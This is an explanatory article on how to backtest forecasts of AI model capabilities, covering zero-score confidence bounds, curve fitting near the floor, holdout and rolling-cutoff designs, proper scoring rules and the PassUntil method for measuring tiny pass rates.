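# Backtesting AI capability forecasts by fitting on weaker models and predicting stronger ones

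## What is a backtest of a capability forecast, and why do zero scores need one?

A capability forecast predicts how well a stronger or later AI model will do on a given task or benchmark. Forecasters usually make one by fitting a curve to the scores of existing models and extending it. A backtest checks this method using only existing models. The forecaster fits the curve to the weaker or earlier models (the fit set), predicts the scores of the stronger or later ones (the held-out set), and compares the predictions with the actual scores.

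Forecasting is hardest when every model tested so far has failed the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ask whether the next generation of models will do noticeably better if all current models answer no better than chance. They expect the answer to matter to developers, policymakers and investors. Developers have to settle a model's data and design before they pay for the training run, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), extensive tuning of the individual model is not feasible for runs as large as GPT-4's. When safety evaluators argue that a model cannot carry out a dangerous task, their evidence is often a record of failed attempts, and they need to know whether the same argument will hold for the next model.

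### Scores, scale and the curves that join them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The pass rate is the probability that a model solves a task in one attempt. Evaluators estimate it by counting the model's successes over many attempts at one task or a batch of similar ones. The lowest possible score is zero on tasks with free-form answers, but blind guessing earns about 50% on multiple-choice questions with two options. The floor is the range in which measured scores are zero or no better than guessing, so differences between models do not show.

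Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. This gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP for Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts the next token, in units called nats, so lower is better. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 14% (e⁻²), on a geometric average, and a loss of 1.5 nats means about 22%.

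A scaling law is a fitted formula that links loss or task performance to a measure of scale. OpenAI used L(C) = aCᵇ + c for GPT-4's loss, where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that more compute can't remove. Loss follows such formulas closely, but Snell and colleagues point out that success on particular tasks is generally much harder to predict.

Pass rates also need a different shape of curve, since they cannot go above 100%. Forecasters often choose the S-shaped logistic curve:

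p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the scale of the model, usually the logarithm of its training compute, m is the midpoint at which the pass rate reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Far below the midpoint, the curve is very close to zero but never reaches it. The horizontal axis can also be something other than compute. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a periodically updated page from the evaluation organisation METR, fits one logistic curve per AI agent, using the time a human expert needs for the task as x.

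### How much a zero score rules out

Suppose a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task. If its pass rate is p, the probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest pass rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3%.

For n failed attempts, the shortcut 3/n gives nearly the same answer. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no adverse events in a series of more than 30 patients. The bound loosens quickly with fewer trials. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training language models to abstain when they are unsure, gives the example of 16 failed answers, which still allow a pass rate of up to 13.4% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, one failed attempt at one task rules out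 only pass rates above 95%.

Even a model with a 3% pass rate will succeed at least once in 100 fresh attempts about 95% of the time. Below 3%, the score barely distinguishes one pass rate from another. A model with a true pass rate of 1% will score zero out of 100 in 37% of such tests, rising to 90% at a pass rate of 0.1% and 99% at 0.01%. Pass rates could therefore improve a hundredfold over three successive models, from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1%, and all three models would still score zero about one time in three.

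The usual error bars on benchmark scores hide this. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a measured pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is zero when the measured rate is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using the formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 0 out of 100, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from zero to about 3.7%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the 3% above because that bound is one-sided and puts all of the 5% on the upper end.

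None of these upper limits is a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. The older agent had a known risk of 0.15%, and including that knowledge in the calculation lowers the upper limit to 0.11%. The conclusion from a run of zeros therefore depends heavily on what one already believes, and in AI forecasting that belief has to come from more attempts, other tasks, or an assumed curve. A backtest helps show whether such an assumption deserves trust.

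The same arithmetic limits what safety evaluators can claim. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test in which 520 prompts draw no harmful output from a model. That result is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 as it is if the rate is 1 in 2,000, so it barely distinguishes the two. By Kaur's formula, the test would need about 4,600 prompts for a clean result to be ten times less likely under the higher rate. To distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 200 equally well, 458 prompts are enough, so a clean result can be good evidence against fairly common failures.

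A zero score supports a weaker claim about safety when an agent can try repeatedly, and how much weaker depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous four-step task where an agent has failed ten out of ten tries at each step. The evaluators want 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the test results support that claim for up to 169 step attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has passed, they support it for only 10. Both figures assume that success rates in real use never exceed those in the test, which the test cannot check. That assumption could fail, most obviously, for a model stronger than the one tested.

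### Many curves through the same zeros

A logistic curve will usually fit a row of zeros very well, but that fit is little evidence that its predictions for stronger models are right. In an invented example, three models trained on 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP each fail all 100 of their attempts. Two possible curves have the same steepness (k = 5), so that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by about 150. One has its midpoint at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the other at 10²⁷. Under the nearer curve, the strongest of the three models has a pass rate of 0.055%, and all 300 attempts would fail about 95% of the time. Under the farther curve, they would practically always all fail, so the data give almost no reason to prefer either curve. Yet for a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP, the nearer curve predicts a pass rate of 92% and the farther one about 1 in 22,000.

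The algebra makes the trouble plain. If the strongest fitted model sits at x_s and its pass rate is at most 2.95%, the logistic formula gives

k(m − x_s) ≥ ln(0.9705 / 0.0295) ≈ 3.5.

A zero score gives only one inequality for two unknowns, the curve's midpoint and its steepness k. If k = 5, the midpoint is at least 0.7 orders of magnitude away, a factor of five in compute. If the curve is steeper, the midpoint could be closer. There is no upper limit on the distance, and a curve that never rises above zero also fits.

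Scores above zero constrain the curve much better, but a curve that fits them closely can still mislead. METR fitted an exponential trend to its measurements of 15 leading models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted the same measurements with an S-shaped curve that had already passed its steepest point. The two curves roughly agree about the past, but the first predicts that growth will keep accelerating and the second that it will slow. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule out either.

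### Emergent abilities

The standard term "emergent" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As a consequence, they add, nobody could have predicted the ability simply by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. On a plot of score against scale, performance stays near random up to some threshold and then rises well above it. The emergence point is the scale or pretraining loss at which the rise begins. The definition is still used, for instance in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which also records the objection that the suddenness may be an artefact of the metric.

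Word in Context, a benchmark on which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how chance-level scores can mislead even capable people. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example (the one-shot setting). Wei and colleagues recount that its developers suggested the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Chinchilla, a later model from DeepMind, also scored at chance. Google's PaLM then scored above chance without the redesign, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, roughly five times Chinchilla's. Anyone who had taken the earlier scores as proof that scale would not help would have been wrong within one generation of models.

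The definition depends on which models were tested and how carefully, which matters for backtests. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The ability was not strictly absent in the smaller models, since random guessing would almost never produce the right sum. A forecaster with the 1% and 8% scores has to extend a curve that has begun to rise, while one whose models all score zero has to predict the first success with much less evidence. Snell and colleagues call these situations post-emergence and pre-emergence. They wrote in 2024 that post-emergence prediction is often accurate, but that there was no known method for pre-emergence prediction before their own proposal.

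The wording rules out prediction by *simply* extrapolating the benchmark score, but some other measurement of the same weak models might still predict how stronger models will score. Only a test on stronger models can show whether any such measurement works.

### Three grades of test

The weakest grade is a fit to data already seen, in which the forecaster draws a curve through all available scores and reports how closely it passes them. METR's exponential trend, for example, had an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). A close fit doesn't show that the method predicts well, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters will pass close to any set of points. Near the floor, as shown above, even a rigid formula will.

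A retrospective holdout is stricter, and it is what most people mean by a backtest. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto sorted 77 public models by training compute. By default, they fitted their formulas to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then checked the predictions on the other 30. They also kept the stronger models out of every preparatory step, such as filling in missing scores. A holdout is still weak in one respect, because the outcomes already exist. Someone who knows roughly how the stronger models did can choose a task, metric, formula or cutoff to suit those results, even without meaning to.

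In a registered prediction, the forecaster fixes the method and publishes or time-stamps the forecast before the outcome exists, so knowing the outcome can't influence the forecast. Ruan and colleagues also did this, publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and testing them on 20 newer models that September. The drawback is that the forecaster has to wait for new models, and each one gives only a few outcomes to score.

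OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before the training run had finished, and most of them were accurate. But the method works only if the small models' pass rates can be measured, and OpenAI wrote that very low pass rates "are difficult or impossible to estimate". It therefore fitted its formula only to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, and left the 15 hardest problems out of the predictions.

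## How is such a backtest set up and scored?

To set up a backtest, a forecaster chooses a task and a metric, orders the models from weaker to stronger, and picks the cutoff between the fit set and the held-out set. The forecaster then fits a forecast to the weaker models, predicts the results of the stronger ones, and scores the predictions. Choices at each step can change the backtest's result. When model performance is near the metric's floor, even the scoring rule can determine which of two forecasts looks better.

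### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests several models on a programming task. A model trained with 10²² FLOP succeeds in 1 of 1,000 attempts, and one trained with 10²³ FLOP succeeds in 8 of 1,000. Two stronger models, trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, make up the held-out set. The numbers are invented, and the calculations assume the attempts are independent.

Before fitting the curve, the developer must decide what counts as a solution and what tools, instructions and time each model gets. These choices can change a score a lot. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The best public system known to use the same model scored 62.2%. If only the stronger models in a backtest had the better setup, the forecast would look too low even if the curve was right.

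The next choice is a formula. One candidate is the logistic curve from the previous section, which becomes a straight line when one plots the log-odds of success against the logarithm of compute:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b log₁₀ C

Another candidate makes a straight line out of ln(−ln p):

ln(−ln p) = c − d log₁₀ C

Under this second formula, −ln p falls as a power of compute. OpenAI used such a power law to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, averaging −ln p over the problems.

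Each formula has two adjustable numbers and the fit set has two models, so both formulas fit exactly. Under the first, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 2.09, from −6.91 to −4.82. Two more tenfold increases give −2.73 and −0.65, or pass rates of 6.1% and 34%. Under the second, a tenfold increase multiplies −ln p by 0.699, from 6.91 to 4.83. Two more give 3.37 and 2.36, or pass rates of only 3.4% and 9.5%.

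Now suppose the stronger models succeed in 50 and 300 of their 1,000 attempts. For s successes in n attempts, the binomial log score of a forecast p is

s ln p + (n − s) ln(1 − p),

leaving out a constant that is the same for every forecast. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Training compute | Measured pass rate | Log-odds line (score) | Line in ln(−ln p) (score) | Lead of the log-odds line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
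| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% | 6.1% (−199.6) | 3.4% (−201.8) | 2.2 nats |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 30% | 34% (−615.2) | 9.5% (−777.2) | 162 nats |

A lead of 2.2 nats means that the measured result was about nine times as likely under one forecast as under the other. That isn't enough to choose between the formulas, because each fitted line depends partly on a single success. If the weakest model's true pass rate were 0.05%, it would have a 30% chance of scoring exactly 1 out of 1,000. With that rate, the second formula would predict 4.7% at 10²⁴ FLOP, very close to the measured 5%, but 14% at 10²⁵, less than half the measured 30%. The result at 10²⁴ therefore hardly helps to choose between the formulas, and the result at 10²⁵ is much stronger evidence.

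The log-odds line is just as sensitive. If the weakest model's true rate were 0.2%, which also fits the data well, the line would predict 12% at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 34%. Economists have separate tests for these two sources of error. Clark and McCracken's survey *Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (2011) distinguishes judging a forecasting equation as if its true coefficients were known from judging it with coefficients estimated from limited data. Capability forecasts use estimated coefficients, so a good formula can still produce a bad forecast. A fair test would average the predictions of every plausible curve, weighted by how well each curve fits the weak models, and score that average.

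Assuming that the attempts are independent also overstates the evidence. Suppose the 1,000 attempts were ten attempts at each of 100 problems, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same problem. They would carry about as much information as 182 independent attempts, and the two leads would shrink to roughly 0.4 and 29 nats. The example also has only one model at each scale, which more attempts can't fix. A thousand attempts measure that model's pass rate well, but another model trained with the same compute on different data might do much better or worse.

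### Keeping the stronger models out of the fit

Any processing of the data before fitting the curve counts as part of the fit. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn that smoothing or normalising a whole time series before splitting it lets information from the test period into the fit. The same can happen in a backtest on AI models if the forecaster computes a measure of general ability from all the models' benchmark scores before setting the strong models aside.

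Pimpale and colleagues used such a measure, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. When testing it, they recomputed the weights at each step from the models available by then and left out the benchmark they were trying to predict. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used one method that sorts models into bins by training compute, and they likewise set the bin edges using only the fit set.

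Rules like these do nothing about choices that a forecaster makes with the results already in mind, which need other remedies.

### Which models to hold out

A cutoff requires an ordering, and the choice of ordering determines which real question the backtest imitates.

Ordering the models by training compute reproduces the problem of a developer who has trained small models and wants to predict what a run ten or a hundred times larger would achieve. This works best within one family of models, where the data and design stay much the same. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning improves small models, used four sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters. The researchers left out every run of one size, refitted the whole procedure, predicted the missing runs, and repeated this for each size. Only leaving out the 680-million-parameter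 models tests whether the fit can predict models larger than those it was fitted on, and the paper treats the error in that case as the minimum to expect for still larger models.

Random cross-validation, a standard method in machine learning, has the same weakness as leaving out a middle size. It puts strong models in both the training and test sets, so the forecaster mostly interpolates between models in the training set.

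A forecaster can also rank models by their score on a task and hold out the highest-scoring ones. The backtest then checks predictions of how better models will perform, whatever made them better. This helps when developers keep their training compute secret. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on two benchmarks for AI agents because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute was used to train models such as GPT-4.

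Splitting by score is also the surest way to simulate the situation where every model fails, since the forecaster can put every model above the floor in the held-out set. A compute cutoff doesn't guarantee this. On arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues found that their usual cutoff left so many nearly perfect models in the fit set that prediction became trivial, so they lowered it to a quarter of its value. However, among models with equal compute, splitting by score holds out those that did unusually well and keeps those that did badly in the fit set, so a curve fitted against compute will tend to be too low.

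Holding out a whole family tests whether a forecast transfers to a developer with different data and a different design. On its own, this is a weak test of predictions about stronger models, because a new family may be no better than the old ones. It works better alongside another split. Once the public leaderboard they relied on had closed, Zhang and colleagues tested models released later and separated those built on familiar base models from those in new families.

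Ordering by release date matches what a policymaker usually wants to know: how good will AI models be next year? A later model may have more compute, better data, a better training method, or all of these, and the forecaster doesn't have to say which. But a later model isn't always a stronger one, since companies keep releasing small, cheap models. Pimpale and colleagues therefore scored their full forecasts only on models at the frontier, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. (For forecasts from compute, they used the same rule with less compute in place of an earlier date.)

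Backtests that split models by date can test different things. Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and tested each curve on the next period. They scored only models within the range of compute that both periods covered. Their test therefore measures whether the relationship between compute and the best attainable scores shifts over time, but provides little evidence about whether the curve holds for models larger than any in the fit set.

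### Moving the cutoff

A single cutoff can mislead if something unusual happened just after it, so forecasters in business and economics move the cutoff forward and test again. They call this rolling-origin evaluation. With an expanding window, the forecaster fits the first period and predicts the second, then fits the first two and predicts the third, and so on. The forecaster can also keep the window the same length by dropping the oldest data each time, as Zhang and colleagues did by fitting one period at a time.

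*The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of business forecasting, uses an expanding window partly because some of its series are short. The record of AI models is also very short, so old models add useful data, but they can mislead if developers have since changed how they train models. Pimpale and colleagues split 38 models into four groups of roughly equal size by release date, which gave them three tests. These tests aren't independent, because the models from the first test are also in the fit set for the second and third. Pimpale and colleagues add that some test periods lasted only two months, so their results are little guide to forecasts a year or more ahead.

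Hewamalage and colleagues warn against averaging the errors of near and far forecasts together, since a method that predicts the next step well may be useless 400 steps ahead. For capability forecasts, this means reporting the error separately for each distance ahead. To measure how error grows with distance, the forecaster can keep the same held-out model and move the cutoff back, which is called a cutoff sweep.

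In the invented example, the forecasts extrapolated two orders of magnitude to the 10²⁵ FLOP model. Suppose the forecaster instead draws each line through the results at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so that it extrapolates only one order of magnitude. The log-odds line now predicts 26% instead of 34%, and the other line predicts 16% instead of 9.5%. The gap between their log scores falls from 162 nats to about 60, although the measured result is still 300 successes in 1,000 attempts.

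*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides a real example of a sweep, though it deals with benchmarks that have become too easy rather than ones where models score zero. In its most successful method, an AI judge compares a new model's correct solutions to easy problems with those of older reference models, and the researchers use these comparisons to estimate how well the new model will do on hard problems. This requires answers from the new model, which a true forecast would not have, but a forecasting backtest can use the same test design. The researchers kept the new models fixed, all from early 2026, and used progressively older reference models. On science questions, the mean squared error rose from 0.25 with references from late 2025 to 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. These errors are on a scale of ability that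 also accounts for the difficulty of each question.

A simple baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the late-2025 references worked better than the full method with references from early 2025, so recent data mattered more than the better method.

Moving a cutoff back changes the distance, but it can also leave fewer models in the fit set and remove the most informative ones. The same researchers found that dropping the strongest references hurt predictions much more than dropping the weakest. In another test, they kept the references fixed and predicted models up to two half-year periods older or newer. The error rose from 0.14 one period away to 0.59 two periods away, with no significant difference between older and newer models. This suggests that the method predicted unfamiliar models poorly in general, not just newer, stronger ones.

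Distance in time can also hide a sudden change in how models work. The test models from early 2025 were the first in the study to include reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. With older models as references, the method underestimated five reasoning models in mathematics, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same half-year. A sweep that included no such change would have made the method look more reliable than it was.

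Ruan and colleagues varied the held-out share of models from 60% down to 5% and summarised each method by the area under its error curve. This area is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show whether a method with a small area did well far beyond the cutoff or only close to it, so the full curve is worth reporting too. Reporting every cutoff also prevents the forecaster from presenting only the cutoff that worked best.

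### Scoring forecasts near zero

The usual measure of error is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and measured scores. It works reasonably well in the middle of the scale, but near zero it gives a low error to a forecast of "always zero". If the true pass rate is p, any constant forecast above 2p has a larger error than a forecast of zero. For a task with a pass rate of 0.1%, predicting 0.25% therefore counts as worse than predicting that the model will never succeed.

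Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, used the same numbers to criticise this popular score for weather forecasts. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. Jewson considers a forecast of zero a failure for an event that does sometimes happen, and 0.25% a reasonable attempt, but the Brier score gives the forecast of zero the better score. He recommends scores based on likelihood, such as the log score above.

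The log score of a single forecast is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster gave success a probability of zero and the model succeeds even once, the score is minus infinity, and no later forecast can make up for it. A model with a pass rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, so a forecast of zero would probably get that score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, so it suits forecasts of pass rates near zero.

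Both scores do have an important property in common. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, a scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. For the log score, the expected result of forecasting x when the true probability is p is

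p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x).

The slope of this expression is p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is zero only when x = p, so the honest forecast is the best one. The Brier score is also strictly proper, so Jewson's example doesn't show that it rewards dishonesty. The objection is about how the score ranks two imperfect forecasts, and it applies to backtests because all the forecasts they rank are imperfect.

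Mean absolute error is not a proper scoring rule when applied to single attempts, because a forecast of 0% has the smallest expected error for any pass rate below 50%. Counting how often a forecast falls on the correct side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0% and 49% get the same score.

An infinite penalty is awkward in practice, but limiting it brings back the bias towards zero for very low probabilities, which are the ones that matter here. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that the log score is no longer proper if it treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Someone who believes the chance of success is 0.05% would do better to report zero, because the penalty after a success is the same and the score after a failure is slightly better.

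A better remedy is for the forecaster to avoid near-certain predictions. If a curve gives a pass rate of one in a billion, a single success adds a penalty of about 21 nats, enough to decide a whole backtest, even though that success could come from a grading mistake or a leaked answer. Before seeing any results, the forecaster can mix a small fixed probability of such surprises into the forecast. This limits the penalty without changing the scoring rule.

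*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) argues that the choice of score should depend on the task, and that the less severe Brier score may be suitable when overconfidence is less dangerous. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) argues that the log score is better for decisions about rare, high-impact events. Claims that a model can't carry out a dangerous task fall into this category.

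The error in log-odds, which compares the predicted odds of success with the measured odds, is easier to interpret than a total in nats. At 10²⁵ FLOP in the example, the log-odds line was 0.20 too high and the other line was 1.41 too low, so the other line underestimated the odds of success by a factor of about four. Confusing 0.1% with 1% gives a large error in log-odds but a small one in RMSE. The error in log-odds is undefined when a held-out model scores exactly zero. Adding half a success and half a failure gives a finite value, but that value depends on the number of attempts. Zero successes in 100 attempts becomes a log-odds of −5.3, and zero in 1,000 becomes −7.6.

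For planning, it may be more useful to know how far off a forecast was about the emergence point. This requires choosing a threshold, say a pass rate of 10%. The log-odds line crosses it at 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other line at 1.2 × 10²⁵. Interpolating between the two held-out models puts the actual crossing at about 2.3 × 10²⁴, so the first forecast was slightly early and the second was late by a factor of five in compute. Pimpale and colleagues cite a doubling time of about nine months for the compute of large training runs. At that rate, a factor of five takes about 21 months. If no held-out model reaches the threshold, the backtest can show only that the emergence point lies at more compute than any of them used, so it can't distinguish a forecast of ten times that compute from one of a thousand times.

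A simpler option is to turn the forecast into a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the 10²⁵ FLOP model solve at least 10% of its attempts?", and use the Brier score. Taken at face value, the log-odds line makes a yes practically certain. The other line predicts a pass rate of 9.5%, so a yes would have about a 30% probability by chance alone. The measured pass rate was 30%, so the answer is yes and the Brier scores are about 0 and 0.5. With a threshold of 5%, both forecasts would have scored almost perfectly, and with a threshold of 20%, the second would have scored close to 1, the worst possible. The forecaster should therefore fix the threshold in advance, preferably at a level that would change someone's decision, and ask about many tasks.

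### Baselines, and why forecasting too low is worse

A forecast's error is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Hewamalage and colleagues consider a comparison with simple forecasts essential. The simplest predicts that the last observed value won't change, and for a series that moves at random, no other method can do better except by luck.

If the last model in the fit set scored zero, a forecast of no change becomes an "always zero" forecast. Under the log score, any forecast that allows for success will beat it once a single success appears. Laplace's rule of succession gives a fairer baseline by estimating the pass rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts. After 1,000 failures, that is about 0.1%. A useful backtest reports "always zero" under RMSE, where that forecast is strong, and the Laplace version under the log score.

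A formula can beat such a baseline and still be wrong. In the example, repeating the last pass rate of 0.8% gives a log score of −1,454 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The line in ln(−ln p) scores 677 nats higher, although it predicted less than a third of the measured rate.

A method that uses extra information should also beat a curve based on compute alone. Ruan and colleagues compared their method with curves based on compute and on model size. Zhang and colleagues also included a constant that ignores compute. On later models, their main error measure was 0.00623 for the constant, 0.00493 for an S-shaped curve, and 0.00500 for a step function with one value per range of compute. Using compute reduced the error, but the exact shape of the curve barely mattered. These later models were within the range of compute covered by the fit. Beyond that range, the shape can matter a great deal, as the two formulas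 in the example show.

Standard scores penalize forecasts that are too high or too low in broadly similar ways, but the two errors can have different consequences. Suppose a company argues that its next model needs no special safeguards because it won't be able to help with a cyberattack. A forecast that is too low may lead the company to release a dangerous model without protection, while one that is too high may lead it to pay for tests or precautions it doesn't need. A backtest supporting such an argument should report the two kinds of error separately, because the average error can be small even when forecasts tend to be too low.

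Zhang and colleagues measured error with pinball loss, which penalizes scores above the predicted boundary more than scores below it. They wanted a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of compute would score at or below, so the loss penalizes a score one point above the boundary 49 times as much as a score one point below it (0.98 divided by 0.02). The result is an upper bound rather than a best guess, and an upper bound can be useless even if it is never too low, as a bound of 100% would be.

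Zhang and colleagues also compared the share of later models that stayed at or below the boundary with the intended 98%. This check needs many held-out results. In 20 independent tests, a bound that fails 2% of the time will show no failures about two times in three, and one that fails 10% of the time will still show none about one time in eight.

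## Can very small success rates in weak models predict stronger ones?

A model that fails its first 100 attempts at a task may still succeed once in every 10,000. If evaluators can measure pass rates that low, and the rates rise steadily from one model to the next, forecasters can extrapolate the trend to stronger models even when an ordinary benchmark scores all the weaker ones at zero. Measuring such low rates directly takes an enormous number of attempts. Because each attempt by an AI agent takes a lot of time and compute, researchers have tried to estimate agents' tiny pass rates with less compute by splitting a task into steps or giving the agent hints.

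### PassUntil

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed PassUntil, a method that samples answers to a problem until r of them are correct. The estimated pass rate is r divided by the number of attempts, so a model that needs 40,000 attempts to get two correct answers has an estimated pass rate of 0.005%. Easy problems need few attempts, which leaves more for the hard ones.

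The estimate r/K is the pass rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable. To save computing, Hu and colleagues set r to only 1 or 2, so single estimates are rough. With r = 1, estimates are also too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. If the true pass rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%. This bias is proportionally larger at lower pass rates, so it can make progress from weak to strong models look slower than it is. With r = 2, the average estimate is about 0.2%, still twice the true rate.

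PassUntil also caps sampling, at 100,000 attempts per problem on most tasks and 10,000 on HumanEval. A model that fails all 100,000 attempts could still have a pass rate of up to 0.003%. PassUntil can therefore detect pass rates about a thousand times lower than a test of 100 attempts can, but it still has a lower limit. Below that limit, a forecaster needs some other signal, such as how weak models respond to fine-tuning on the task.

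When success rates are this small, lucky guesses can outnumber real successes. PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice questions because blind guesses often succeed, and a model can pass even some free-form questions without solving them. The Emoji Movie task asks for the film described by a row of emojis, and the grader accepts any output that contains the title. Some titles are common words, such as "It", which a weak model may produce by accident. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 questions for this reason. They also removed three of the 50 questions in the Date Understanding task because the model could copy the answer from the question.

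### A law for tiny pass rates

To extend the measured rates to a larger model, Hu and colleagues derived a formula from the scaling law for loss. Suppose a problem has one dominant correct answer. The model's probability of producing it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each of these is e to the power of minus the loss on that token. If the loss on token i falls as cᵢN^(−a), where N is the number of parameters, the pass rate is

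PU = exp(−c₁N^(−a)) × exp(−c₂N^(−a)) × … = exp(−cN^(−a)),

where c is the sum of the cᵢ. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

ln(−ln PU) = ln c − a ln N.

This is the second formula from the worked example in the previous section, with model size in place of compute. The derivation assumes that a large enough model would have zero loss on the answer, and that the loss on every token falls at the same rate. The assumption of one dominant answer is doubtful for programming, where many programs pass the same tests. Only testing can show whether the formula works anyway.

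Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, one on code alone and one on a mixture of code and other text. The models in each series had 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. In each series, they fitted the law to the six smaller models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the pass rate of the largest. In one version they fitted a single line to the average pass rate on each task, and in the other they fitted a separate line to each problem and averaged the predictions.

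The second version makes sense because problems improve at very different speeds. On one easy HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. On a hard problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three had pass rates of 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81%. An average pass rate would mostly reflect the easy problem. When a problem had too few successes to fit a line, Hu and colleagues predicted the large model's loss on a reference answer and converted that loss into a pass rate, using the relationship they had measured on easier problems.

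| Task (model series) | Measured pass rate | Per-problem fit (relative error) | Single-line fit (relative error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 0.05990 | 0.05987 (−0.05%) | 0.06550 (+9%) |
| HumanEval (2) | 0.04279 | 0.04402 (+2.9%) | 0.05191 (+21%) |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.00346 | 0.00352 (+1.7%) | 0.00377 (+9%) |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.002608 | 0.003112 (+19%) | 0.002381 (−9%) |

The paper's abstract gives the 0.05% error, which is the best of the four per-problem results. Highlighting the best result is a common fault in reporting backtests. The worst error is 19%, on a task where the simpler method did better. Even 19% is small for a pass rate of about 0.25%, at which most tests of 100 attempts would produce no successes.

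But the law was tested only slightly beyond the fitted models. The held-out model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest fitted one and used about 2.5 times as much training compute. It succeeded in at most 6% of its attempts, so the test doesn't show whether the law can predict when a model will reach 50%. The test also didn't require predicting a task's first success. Some of the small models had already succeeded at Emoji Movie on rare occasions, although it is a standard example of an emergent ability and they would have seemed to fail it completely on an ordinary benchmark.

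### Tasks that improve faster than the law

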